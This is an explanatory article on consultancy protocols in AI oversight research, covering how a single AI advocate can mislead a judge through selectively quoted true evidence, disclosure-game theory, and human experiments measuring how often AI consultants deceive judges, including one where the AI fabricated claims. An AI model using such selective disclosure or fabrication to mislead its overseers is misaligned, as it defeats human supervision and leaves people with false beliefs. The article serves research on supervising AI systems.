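# Single-advocate consultancy: how one AI advocate can mislead a judge who cannot check its sources

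## Why true but selected evidence can mislead

In AI safety research, a consultancy is a protocol in which a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer to a question before a judge. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model that may ask questions and then decides whether to accept the answer. The consultant has information or skill that the judge lacks. In many experiments it can read a source, such as a story, that the judge cannot open. Researchers use consultancy to study how well people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and often compare it with debate, in which two advocates argue for opposing answers before the same judge.

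A consultant can mislead a judge without fabricating anything, by quoting true passages that favour its answer and leaving out the rest. A judge who cannot open the source sees only the quotations. How much they should change the judge's mind depends on how the consultant chose them.

### Three passages out of twenty

Suppose a source has 20 passages that bear on a question with two possible answers, A and B, and A is true. Fifteen passages support the true answer and five support the false one. The judge knows this split but not which answer is true, and so starts by giving each a 50% probability. The judge then reads three passages, all of which support B.

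Suppose chance picked them, as if someone had opened the source at random. There are 1,140 ways to take 3 passages from 20. If B were true, fifteen passages would favour it, and 455 of the 1,140 combinations would contain nothing else. If A is true, only five passages favour B, and 10 combinations qualify. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each answer, is therefore

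$$\frac{P(\text{three for B}\mid\text{B true})}{P(\text{three for B}\mid\text{A true})}=\frac{455/1140}{10/1140}=45.5$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the judge's starting odds by this ratio. Even odds become 45.5 to 1, so the judge should be about 98% sure of B. The judge has reasoned correctly but reached the wrong answer, because A is true and the random draw happened to favor B. When A is true, a draw comes out this way less than once in a hundred tries.

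Now suppose a consultant arguing for B picked the passages. Even if A is true, five passages favour B, so the consultant can always find three. The judge is certain to see three passages for B whichever answer is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's belief should stay at 50%. If A is true, a judge who treats the passages as a random draw will end up 98% sure of B. This error happens every time a consultant argues for the wrong answer, whereas chance alone would cause it in fewer than one case in a hundred.

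Judges seldom know for certain how their evidence was chosen. If a judge gives a 10% chance that a consultant for B picked the passages and a 90% chance that they were drawn at random, the likelihood ratio drops from 45.5 to about 4.3, and belief in B drops from 98% to 81%. At a 50% chance of selection, belief is 58%. A little suspicion removes most of the evidence's weight because, if A is true, a random draw would rarely produce three passages for B, while a consultant could produce them at will. Selection is then the more likely explanation for the passages, even if the judge gave it only a small chance at first.

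Asking for more passages would help in this example. A wrong-side consultant, meaning one who argues for the false answer, has only five passages that favour B, so a judge able to read six could demand six, and a consultant who produced them would have proved that B is correct. But this works only because the source is short and the judge knows the count. In a source of 400 passages with the same proportions, 100 would favour the false answer, and the judge would have to read 101.

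Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled the general form of this problem. A salesman has N pieces of data about a product, and a buyer can take in only k of them. The salesman may conceal data but cannot misreport it. Milgrom proved that the game has an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, where the salesman always reports the k most favourable items. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, extended the model and measured how much the receiver learns in such an equilibrium by the correlation between the truth and the receiver's action. If the sender can show only a fixed number of items, that correlation can rise a little at first as the pool of available evidence grows, but it must eventually fall towards zero.

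Both effects appear in a simplified model. Each passage favours the true answer with probability 3/4, independently of the others. The consultant argues for B and may show the judge only one passage. The judge initially gives B a 50% chance of being correct and knows how many passages the consultant could search.

| Passages available | Chance that a wrong-side consultant finds one for B | Judge's belief in B after seeing one | Correlation between truth and belief |
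|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 44% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 58% | 63% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 94% | 51% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 50.1% | 0.04 |

The small rise at two passages comes from the consultants who find no favourable quotation. A consultant on the right side finds none only about 6% of the time, so one who finds none is on the wrong side nine times in ten. With ten passages, almost every consultant finds a favourable quotation, so it is almost useless as evidence of which side is right. Texts that give a consultant hundreds of sentences to search fall well below the table's bottom row.

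The judge in this table also knows the size of the pool, which is often unrealistic. Farina and colleagues let both players know it, but they note that in many real settings only the sender does. They made this assumption so that any error in their laboratory games would come from misreading selection and not from wrong guesses about the pool. Receivers in those games were still too optimistic.

Language models can learn to persuade in roughly this way. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, treated persuasion as a choice of what to reveal and scored a sender model by how far it moved a receiver model's stance on contested claims. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model of early 2025, shifted the receiver's stance much more than weaker models did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded successful persuasion made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model comparable to large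 models in persuasiveness. The theory behind their set-up lets the sender commit publicly to a disclosure rule before learning the facts, whereas a consultant makes no such commitment and its judge has to guess the rule.

### The argument that silence forces disclosure

A judge can also reason from what the consultant leaves out. In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom each argued that, under the right conditions, this reasoning defeats concealment altogether, which economists call unravelling.

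*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A seller offers a closed box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as they like. Suppose buyers start by treating an unlabelled box as an average one and pay for 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by stating the number. The boxes that remain unlabelled hold between 0 and 50, about 25 on average, and buyers who work this out pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now prefer to label their boxes, so the average falls to about 12, and the next group starts labelling. This continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Buyers also take a vague label such as "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would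 have said "at least seven".

The proof runs from the top down. In their survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) set it out for a sender who can prove any true fact about itself and a receiver who pays exactly what the sender seems to be worth:

1. The best possible sender can prove that it is the best, so it never accepts less than full value.
2. A sender who has not proved this therefore cannot be the best, and the receiver knows it.
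3. The second-best sender now heads the remaining group, and it too would rather prove its worth than share a price with those below.
4. The same reasoning applies at each level down to the worst sender, who has nothing to gain from proof.

In every equilibrium of this game, the buyer learns the truth. This happens because the buyer adopts what Milgrom described as extreme scepticism, assuming that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, given what he did report. The salesman's best reply is therefore to disclose everything.

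The argument would apply to the source with 20 passages if the judge announced that every passage the consultant did not show would count as evidence against the consultant's answer. A consultant for B who showed three favourable passages would then face an assumed count of 3 for and 17 against. It could improve that count only by showing its other two favourable passages, and it would still lose with 5 for and 15 against. A consultant for A would show its 15 favourable passages and win. The judge would not need a second advocate or access to the source.

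The argument depends on conditions that both economists stated, and nearly all of them fail in a consultancy. Grossman assumed that the seller cannot lie, that buyers can check a statement afterwards at no cost, that communication costs almost nothing, and that buyers know the seller knows the number of apples. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his version can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

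### When the judge does not know what evidence exists

A judge can assume the worst from a consultant's silence only if the consultant certainly has evidence to show. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why company managers often withhold earnings forecasts even though releasing them would not change the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager only sometimes has evidence and cannot prove having none. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), managers in this model disclose evidence that is above a threshold, while those with worse evidence stay silent and cannot be distinguished from those who have none.

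The threshold has an exact definition. Let v be the value the receiver wants to estimate and v* the estimate the receiver forms when the sender shows nothing. A sender with evidence discloses if v is above v* and stays silent if v is below it, so v* has to satisfy

$$v^*=E[\,v \mid \text{the sender has no evidence, or } v\le v^*\,]$$

Ben-Porath and colleagues note that this equation always has exactly one solution. In Grossman's apple example, suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the seller knows the count half the time, informed sellers with fewer than about 41 apples stay silent. If the seller knows it 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about 24, and at 99% to about 9. Even then, sellers with the fewest apples can stay silent because the buyer cannot tell them from sellers who don't know the count.

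*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) notes that Dye's sender discloses more when it is more likely to have evidence, and that Grossman's and Milgrom's full disclosure is the limiting case in which the sender is certain to have it. This pattern does not hold in the paper's own model, where overlapping generations of agents become more selective as friction in communication vanishes, until they disclose only the signal with the highest likelihood ratio.

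A judge should thus be more sceptical when the consultant probably holds more evidence. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, defined when one starting belief "expects more evidence" than another. He proved that this condition holds exactly when the receiver would respond less favourably to every message, whatever the receiver's preferences. A judge who learns that the hidden source is a long, detailed report should discount a partial case more heavily than one who learns that it is a one-page memo.

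In a consultancy the problem takes a simple form. The judge asks whether anything in the source counts against the answer, and the consultant produces nothing. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the consultant is honest or dishonest. An honest consultant never has contrary evidence to show. A dishonest one always has some and hides it 80% of the time. The judge then sees no contrary evidence with probability 1 from an honest consultant and 0.8 from a dishonest one, so

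$$P(\text{honest}\mid\text{nothing shown})=\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.8}\approx 0.56$$

The request has raised the judge's belief from 50% to about 56%. If the dishonest consultant had hidden its evidence only half the time, the belief would have risen to 67%, and if it had done so 95% of the time, to 51%. The answer is useful only to the extent that dishonest consultants sometimes fail to hide their evidence.

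The judge cannot settle the matter by repeating the question, because a dishonest consultant has the same reason to hide its evidence the fifth time as the first. Five requests without result would raise belief in the consultant's honesty to 75% only if each request gave a dishonest one a fresh 20% chance of slipping. Ben-Porath and colleagues discuss a 2003 model by Shin in which long silence does become informative. In that model, a company manager has a new chance at each date to receive proof that a project has succeeded or failed, and investors grow more pessimistic as the dates pass without news. A consultant that read the whole source before the conversation gets no new evidence with each question, so the judge cannot count each refusal as a separate observation.

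The assumption that honest consultants have nothing to hide is generous too. In the source with 20 passages, the consultant arguing for the right side also had five contrary ones. Suppose honest consultants volunteer such passages half the time and dishonest ones only 20% of the time. Silence then lowers the judge's belief that the consultant is honest from 50% to about 38%. If both kinds hide contrary evidence equally often, silence should not change the judge's belief. A consultant rewarded only for winning has little reason to volunteer such evidence on either side. The judge therefore needs to know how both honest and dishonest consultants behave, and cannot learn this from the conversation alone.

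### Costs, limited space and two-way verdicts

Disclosure can fail even when the judge knows that the consultant has the evidence. Grossman gave the example of a doctor whose research on ulcers would reassure a patient, but the patient would need four years of medical school to follow it. In the apple example, suppose that labelling a box costs the seller the value of 5 apples. A seller with 8 apples would then clear the value of only 3 by labelling the box. If unlabelled boxes sell for the price of 5 apples, every seller with fewer than 10 does better to stay silent. Those sellers' boxes hold 5 apples on average, so the price is accurate and they have no reason to start labelling.

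A word limit creates a similar disclosure cost in a consultancy. Quoting a damaging sentence takes few words, but explaining why it matters, or why it matters less than it seems, can take many, and the judge cannot see how much explanation a given point would have needed. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this kind of private cost. If the cost is the same for every sender, the model reduces to the fixed-cost case above. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the model reduces to Dye's, because a sender without evidence behaves like one with an infinite disclosure cost. The paper also shows that unravelling can still occur when costs are positive, contrary to a common belief. Where very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so damning that even senders with fairly bad news disclose it to set themselves apart. That might help a judge when a hidden passage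 could be catastrophic for the consultant's answer. There is less reason to expect it for ordinary questions about a text, where the contrary passages are merely inconvenient.

Limited space does more damage, because it hurts even consultants who are willing to disclose everything. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece, so she cannot prove that she plays both. Similarly, a right-side consultant with fifteen favourable passages but room for only three quotations cannot prove that it has more than three. If the judge assumes the worst about the seventeen passages it hasn't seen, this consultant loses, just as a wrong-side consultant with three quotations would. Extreme scepticism no longer separates the two, so the judge must believe both or neither.

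Requiring the consultant to use all its space does not help either. Farina and colleagues considered rules that force the sender to disclose exactly as many items as the receiver can take in. Such rules prevent the sender from staying silent, but when the pool of evidence is large compared with the space, senders almost always fill the space with their best items anyway.

Whether a consultant has reason to disclose everything also depends on the kind of verdict the judge gives. In the apple example, each extra apple a seller could prove raised the price. But when a judge must pick one of two answers, the consultant gains nothing from further proof once the judge is ready to accept its answer. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, studied senders who can prove any true statement to a receiver who chooses from a finite set of actions, and found that full disclosure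 need not follow. In every equilibrium of their model, the sender does at least as well as it would by revealing everything, and each action the receiver takes is the best one on average across the situations in which the receiver takes it.

Suppose that 60% of consultants argue for the right answer and that all of these could prove it. It is then an equilibrium for consultants to offer no proof and for the judge to accept them all. The consultants who are right already win, so they have no reason to show their proof, and the judge does better by accepting everyone than by rejecting everyone. The judge is then wrong 40% of the time, even though every consultant who was right could have proved it. There is also an equilibrium with full disclosure, in which the judge rejects anyone without proof, so the outcome depends on whether the judge is known to demand proof. Rewarding the consultant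 according to the probability the judge assigns to its answer, instead of for a win or loss, would restore the graded reward that unravelling relies on.

All of these models tie the sender's claims to evidence, but *The Limits of Verifiability* implies that a judge should not always ignore what a consultant cannot document. Its sender knows more than the evidence can prove, and tying claims to evidence makes the sender more credible but less able to correct a misleading record. Requiring verifiable claims therefore helps communication when the two sides' interests diverge enough and hinders it when they are close. Suppose a consultant has read a whole novel and knows that its three best quotations give the wrong impression of a character. Its plain opinion may be worth more than the quotations if it wants the judge to get the answer right, but is worth nothing if it only wants to win, and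 the judge usually cannot tell which it wants.

### What one advocate can prove by showing it

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, offers another way to see the limit. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replaced the human judge with a procedure H that can carry out only a modest amount of computation, which in technical terms means that it runs in polynomial time. Working alone, H can answer the class of questions that computer scientists call P. Now add one advocate with unlimited ability to search. The advocate presents an item x, and H checks it. This arrangement can settle every question q of the form

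$$\exists x.\; H(q,x)$$

which reads "there exists an x that H accepts". These questions make up the class NP, and x is a certificate. Finding the certificate may be enormously hard, but checking it is easy. A filled-in Sudoku grid is one example. If the question is whether a story ever mentions the arrival of a certain letter, a passage in which the letter arrives is another.

Many answers depend on a claim that a certificate of this kind cannot establish, such as that the answer is best or that nothing in the source contradicts it. Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on holiday. If an advocate answers "Alaska", the judge may well find Alaska attractive, but nothing in the answer shows that no better place exists. Such claims have the form "for all y", where y ranges over every possible counterexample, so a single passage can refute them but cannot prove them.

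A judge who cannot open the source, and who reads 3 of its 20 passages and finds nothing contrary in them, knows nothing for certain about the other 17. Only all 20 together prove that no contrary passage exists, and a message containing all of them is no longer short. The corresponding statement about computation in general is the conjecture that "for all" claims do not always have short certificates, known as NP ≠ coNP. Most complexity theorists accept it, but the point about hidden passages follows from counting and does not depend on the conjecture.

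Interpretive questions about a text usually combine the two forms. To establish that a narrator has forgiven her brother, an advocate needs a passage that supports this reading, and nothing else in the book can overturn it. Irving and colleagues write such questions as $\exists x \forall y.\; H(q,x,y)$, meaning that some supporting item x survives every possible rebuttal y. A single advocate supplies x but has no reason to look for y, which is the theoretical argument for having an opponent look for it.

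Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate the same asymmetry with a simpler example. Someone who can play the piano can prove it by performing a sonata, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a good pianist can also bang on the keys at random. Similarly, an honest consultant whose source contains no contrary evidence can't prove that there is none, because a dishonest consultant can make the same claim.

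The certificate argument also holds only if the judge's checks are sound. The formula $\exists x.\; H(q,x)$ is true if any x persuades H, so if the judge has a weakness, a capable advocate's search for a certificate becomes a search for an x that exploits it. Irving and colleagues ran into this problem in a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. An honest player and a dishonest one took turns revealing pixels. Neither could falsify them, but the dishonest player could choose misleading ones. The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels, so it treated the players' selected pixels as a random sample, which is the same error as taking the three passages for B at 45.5 to 1.

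The dishonest player found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only inked pixels. An 8 has strokes where a 5 has blank space, so the honest player could have exposed the lie by revealing one of those blank pixels, but it had no way under the rules to show that a stroke was missing.

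## How often human judges are misled

Unlike the image classifier in the MNIST experiment, people can in principle allow for the way a consultant picks its evidence. Five research groups have measured how often people accept wrong answers anyway. In the two earliest studies, the judges could not read the story they were asked about. In the three later ones, the judges knew less about the subject than the AI did, but no text was hidden from them.

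### Two early experiments with hidden stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for measuring debate. Its questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and were about science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. Most readers given 45 seconds with a story answered these questions wrong, while every reader given unlimited time answered them right. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and the consultant defended one of them, chosen at random. The consultant could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the consultant's arguments, which could run to 1,500 characters a round, including up to 500 characters of verified quotes, passages that software had confirmed to appear word for word in the story. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on New York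 University's debate team, took turns as advocates and judges.

Judges picked the right answer in 74% of 96 human consultancies and in 84% of 154 human debates. If the two protocols worked equally well, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or flawed, so the researchers estimate that the best achievable score was about 92.5%.

Most errors in consultancy came from wrong-side consultants, who deceived their judges 40% of the time. If random assignment split the sides evenly, judges must have accepted about 88% of the right-side consultants' answers. A judge who accepted a human consultant's answer would then have been right only about 69% of the time, and one who rejected it about 83% of the time. The 40% figure comes from roughly 48 wrong-side sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%.

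Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more of the story. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the text on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, and their sessions lasted four rounds instead of 2.7. This is what one would expect if the consultants' choice of passages misled the judges, rather than a shortage of passages.

The judges also misjudged how much they knew. After each round they gave a probability for each answer, and Michael and colleagues scored them at the end by

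$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, so they would have done better not to consult anyone. Each extra round cost them a little, and confident mistakes cost them a lot: a judge who gave the correct answer a 5% chance lost 4.3 points. In debates the average was −0.89.

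A more direct measure is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated judge who claims to be 80% sure is right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues grouped the judges' final answers into ten-point confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The average gap was 0.17 in human consultancies and 0.11 in human debates. When judges were less than 90% confident, they tended to be overconfident in consultancies and underconfident in debates. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both.

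The results changed when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, played the consultant. Over 76 sessions, judges were right 80% of the time, and they did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-4 lied badly. Judges who caught it in a clumsy falsehood, or coaxed it into giving good arguments for the other side, had strong evidence that it was defending the wrong answer. When it defended the right answer, judges caught no such lie but could not rule out having missed one. GPT-4 also made a weak case for true answers. It used only about a third of its quote allowance, and about a quarter of what it quoted repeated earlier passages.

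The researchers add that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar. But with about 38 sessions on each side, the 13-point difference could be due to chance. It is clearer that GPT-4 deceived its judges in only about 13% of wrong-side sessions, far less often than the student debaters did.

The experiment's main weakness is that the debate and consultancy conditions did not run over the same period. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy protocol only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. Some of the ten-point gap between consultancy and debate may therefore reflect who took part and how much practice they had had. Six of the nineteen participants also belonged to the research team. The researchers ran partial checks for these problems, but the gap's p-value was 0.04, so correcting for even a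 small bias could make it statistically insignificant.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of these problems by using the same AI model as advocate throughout and testing all the protocols in the same period. It also used QuALITY's science-fiction stories. The consultant was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection, meaning that it wrote sixteen versions of each argument and a scoring model picked the most persuasive. Every session had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words, whether there were one or two advocates. Software marked which quotes appeared word for word in the story.

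Twenty-one paid judges gave 953 judgements on 47 questions. They chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Judges questioned the AI directly in half of the protocols and read a finished transcript in the other half. In the consultancy transcripts, another copy of GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions. Judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies in both forms, and the difference was clearly significant with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and narrowly significant with live questioning (p = 0.048).

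Wrong-side sessions again accounted for the difference. Results for right-side consultancies were similar to those for debates, while accuracy in wrong-side consultancies varied greatly across judges and questions. If judges erred about as rarely with right-side consultants as in debates, wrong-side consultants must have deceived them in roughly 32% of their sessions to produce an overall error rate of 22%. This 32% rate is well above GPT-4's 13% in the earlier experiment and not far below the student debaters' 40%.

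Here too, judges were better calibrated in debates. Khan and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges tended to be underconfident in debates, but their confidence helped separate good judgements from bad ones. When the researchers discarded judgements on finished debates made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. At every threshold they chose, the remaining judgements were less accurate for consultancies than for debates, so a supervisor who acts only on confident verdicts would still make more mistakes with a consultant than with debaters.

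Pooling several judges' verdicts on the same question raised accuracy under every protocol, so some errors must have been specific to individual judges. But even with pooled verdicts, consultancy was still less accurate than debate.

These results hold up fairly well when the setup changes. Before the main test, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with different models, prompts and argument lengths, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. However, the researchers started with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their answers best, and these people then practised for weeks, so casual users would probably do worse. The 953 judgements also come from the same few people answering the same 47 questions, so they carry less information than 953 independent trials would.

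The 78% accuracy in consultancies overstates how much the judges learned from the consultant. Khan and colleagues showed other people only the questions and the two answers, for a separate set of stories, and those people guessed correctly 60% of the time.

Both experiments are early. Their advocates were students and models from 2023, and the judges had no prior opinion about the invented worlds they read about. Michael and colleagues note that the judge's initial estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of their debates.

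### Judges who already have a view

People who consult an AI about medicine or climate usually already have beliefs about the subject, so a consultant can do harm by talking them out of a correct one. This could rarely happen with the hidden stories.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. In each session, a judge marked a claim true or false, spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and then answered again. The AI had reference sources to cite. There were 448 sessions under each protocol.

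| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy is statistically significant among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) but not among sceptical judges (p = 0.2), who became more accurate under both protocols. The NeurIPS version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements on climate change. Across the two topics, debate's advantage over consultancy ranges from 4 to 10 points, and the figures of 15.2 and 4.7 points for the two groups of judges are unchanged.

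Consultants strongly affected judges' accuracy, but the effects of right-side and wrong-side consultants largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy only moved from 61.4% to 60.0%. By the session counts that Rahman and colleagues give, right-side consultants raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, while wrong-side consultants lowered it from about 61% to 37%. The deception rate, which is the share of wrong-side consultancies in which the judge accepts the wrong answer, was therefore 63%. Some of the deceived judges had believed the false answer from the start, but among judges who began with the right answer and then met a wrong-side consultant, 51% gave it up.

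The two groups of judges differed mostly in how they responded to these wrong-side consultants. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer abandoned it 60% of the time, and sceptical judges 39%. With right-side consultants, the groups finished within about four points of each other. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic also distrust a fluent AI that cites sources, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

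Uncertain judges were the easiest to mislead. Judges who started with the right answer but with confidence of 40% or less finished with the wrong one in 41% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For those who started at 70% or more, the figures were 27% and 13%. Judges' final confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.335 for consultancy and 0.231 for debate (lower is better). A judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became about 20 points more confident, compared with 10 points after a debate.

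The comparison has a sampling flaw. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each. Since the total numbers of consultancies and debates are equal, about 68 people must have judged consultancies, while about 51 judged debates. Any difference between those who did both and those who did only one could affect the result. Each judge also contributed several sessions to the totals.

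In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had each participant judge only once. The study covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Judges chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it merely paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. The advocates were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had no text that the judge was forbidden to see. The judges lacked expertise, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

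Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Among the 92 who read a debate, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy changed little under consultancy because switches in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. About four in ten people in that group changed their answer, 18 from the right statement to the wrong one and 16 from wrong to right. In the debate group, only 4 people switched to the wrong statement, while 19 switched to the right one.

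Judges of consultancies still became more confident, going from 57% to 73%. Confidence rose less in the debate group, from 58% to 68%. This is the clearest calibration failure in any of the human experiments, because the consultancy judges became much surer of answers that were no better than guesses.

The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker than it looks from these figures. The p-value of 0.028 compares the debate group with its own starting point, and a significant gain in one group with no gain in the other does not show that the groups differ. A direct comparison of final accuracy, 53 right out of 92 against 39 out of 80, is far from significant (p ≈ 0.25). Comparing the average change in each group gives p ≈ 0.03, but this is not corrected for the number of tests in the study, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started below chance. With 80 and 92 people,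 the experiment was too small to settle the question. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and experts in the ten subjects did not check them.

Carro and colleagues also sorted their judges by whether they held a true or false general belief about the subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Consultancy lowered accuracy by two to three points in both groups. In the COVID-19 experiment, by contrast, consultancy helped sceptical judges and hurt mainstream ones, so it is too early to conclude that either kind of prior belief protects a judge.

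### Advisors who can invent their evidence

All the judges so far knew that they were taking part in some kind of contest over the truth, which is not how people usually think of using an AI assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered those again. The instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct, but did not mention that the researchers had told it which answer to defend.

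The researchers ran four experiments with this design. They pooled the conversations in which the participant initially disagreed with the AI and the AI's track record did not reveal whether it was right. The AI won the participant over 81% of the time when it defended the true answer. When it defended the false one, it talked participants out of the right answer 71% of the time.

The true answer's advantage depended on how confident people were. The researchers estimated that a participant who was 50% confident was about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. At 90% confidence, the true answer had an advantage of about 17 points. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident in the right answer and held to it. It therefore offers some protection to people who know their subject, but less to a judge in a consultancy, who by definition does not have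 the answer. Participants who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability resisted no better than others. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from experience which advisors to distrust. They gave some participants an AI advisor that was right in the first four conversations and gave others one that was wrong in all four. In the fifth conversation of the third experiment, the AI argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with about 95% confidence.

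| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Participants told the correct answer each time | Participants never told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% accepted the false answer | 38% accepted it |
| Always wrong | 21% accepted it | 48% accepted it |

Participants who never learned the correct answers trusted an advisor that had misled them four times about as much as one that had been right each time; the difference between 38% and 48% was not significant. In the second experiment, which used questions that people were unsure about, the figures were 90% and 89%. Feedback made people more cautious about bad advisors, but an advisor could then exploit a good record. This matters for consultancy because a judge who needs a consultant usually cannot find out afterwards whether the consultant was right.

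Even when people noticed errors, they did not work out the cause. In the first experiment, they rated the consistently wrong advisor as unreliable but thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. A judge who thinks a misleading argument comes from carelessness has less reason to wonder what the advisor left out.

Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no argument. That message persuaded 17% of them to accept a false answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

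The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, ordinary participants recruited online. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of participants when it argued for a false answer and 78% when it argued for a true one. The human advisors persuaded 33% and 65%. Michael and colleagues had found the opposite order, with humans deceiving judges far more often than GPT-4 did. Those humans were practised debaters with the story in front of them, so the comparison is loose, but the models' behaviour also changed. GPT-4.5, the advisor in the first three experiments, sometimes stopped defending a false answer in the middle of a conversation, and an AI that did so seldom persuaded anyone. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. GPT-4's clumsy lying protected judges in 2023, but newer models probably won't reliably lie so clumsily.

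However, Jones and colleagues tested more than selective evidence. Their instructions allowed the AI to make things up, and it made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer. Conversations in which it misled using only true but partial statements made up 1.4% of the total. Participants also had no verified quotes to rely on. The effect of omission therefore cannot be separated from that of fabrication, and the persuasion rates may be higher than a consultant could achieve with true quotes alone.

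The setting probably pushed the rates up in other ways. The researchers paid nothing for correct answers, and conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average. Three of the four experiments used psychology students at a single university. The researchers did not check whether participants still believed the false answers a day later. The study had no debate condition, so it gives no estimate of how much a second advocate would have helped.

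### Hidden texts and missing expertise compared

Averaging the accuracy figures from all five studies would be a mistake because the judges' starting points differ. When researchers hide an invented story from the judges, the judges start close to 50%, and most of their gain above that comes from the advocates. When judges merely lack expertise, they start from whatever they already believe, so the change during the session is more informative than the final score.

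In the studies with a hidden story, the results were as follows. The deception rate for Khan and colleagues is the estimate derived above.

| Study | Consultant | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | 74% | 84% | 40% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 13% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 78% | 88% | About 32% |

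For the studies where judges lacked expertise, the table shows their accuracy before and after the session. The last column includes only judges who began with the right answer and then heard an AI argue for the wrong one.

| Study | AI advocate | Consultancy | Debate | Judges who gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 51% |
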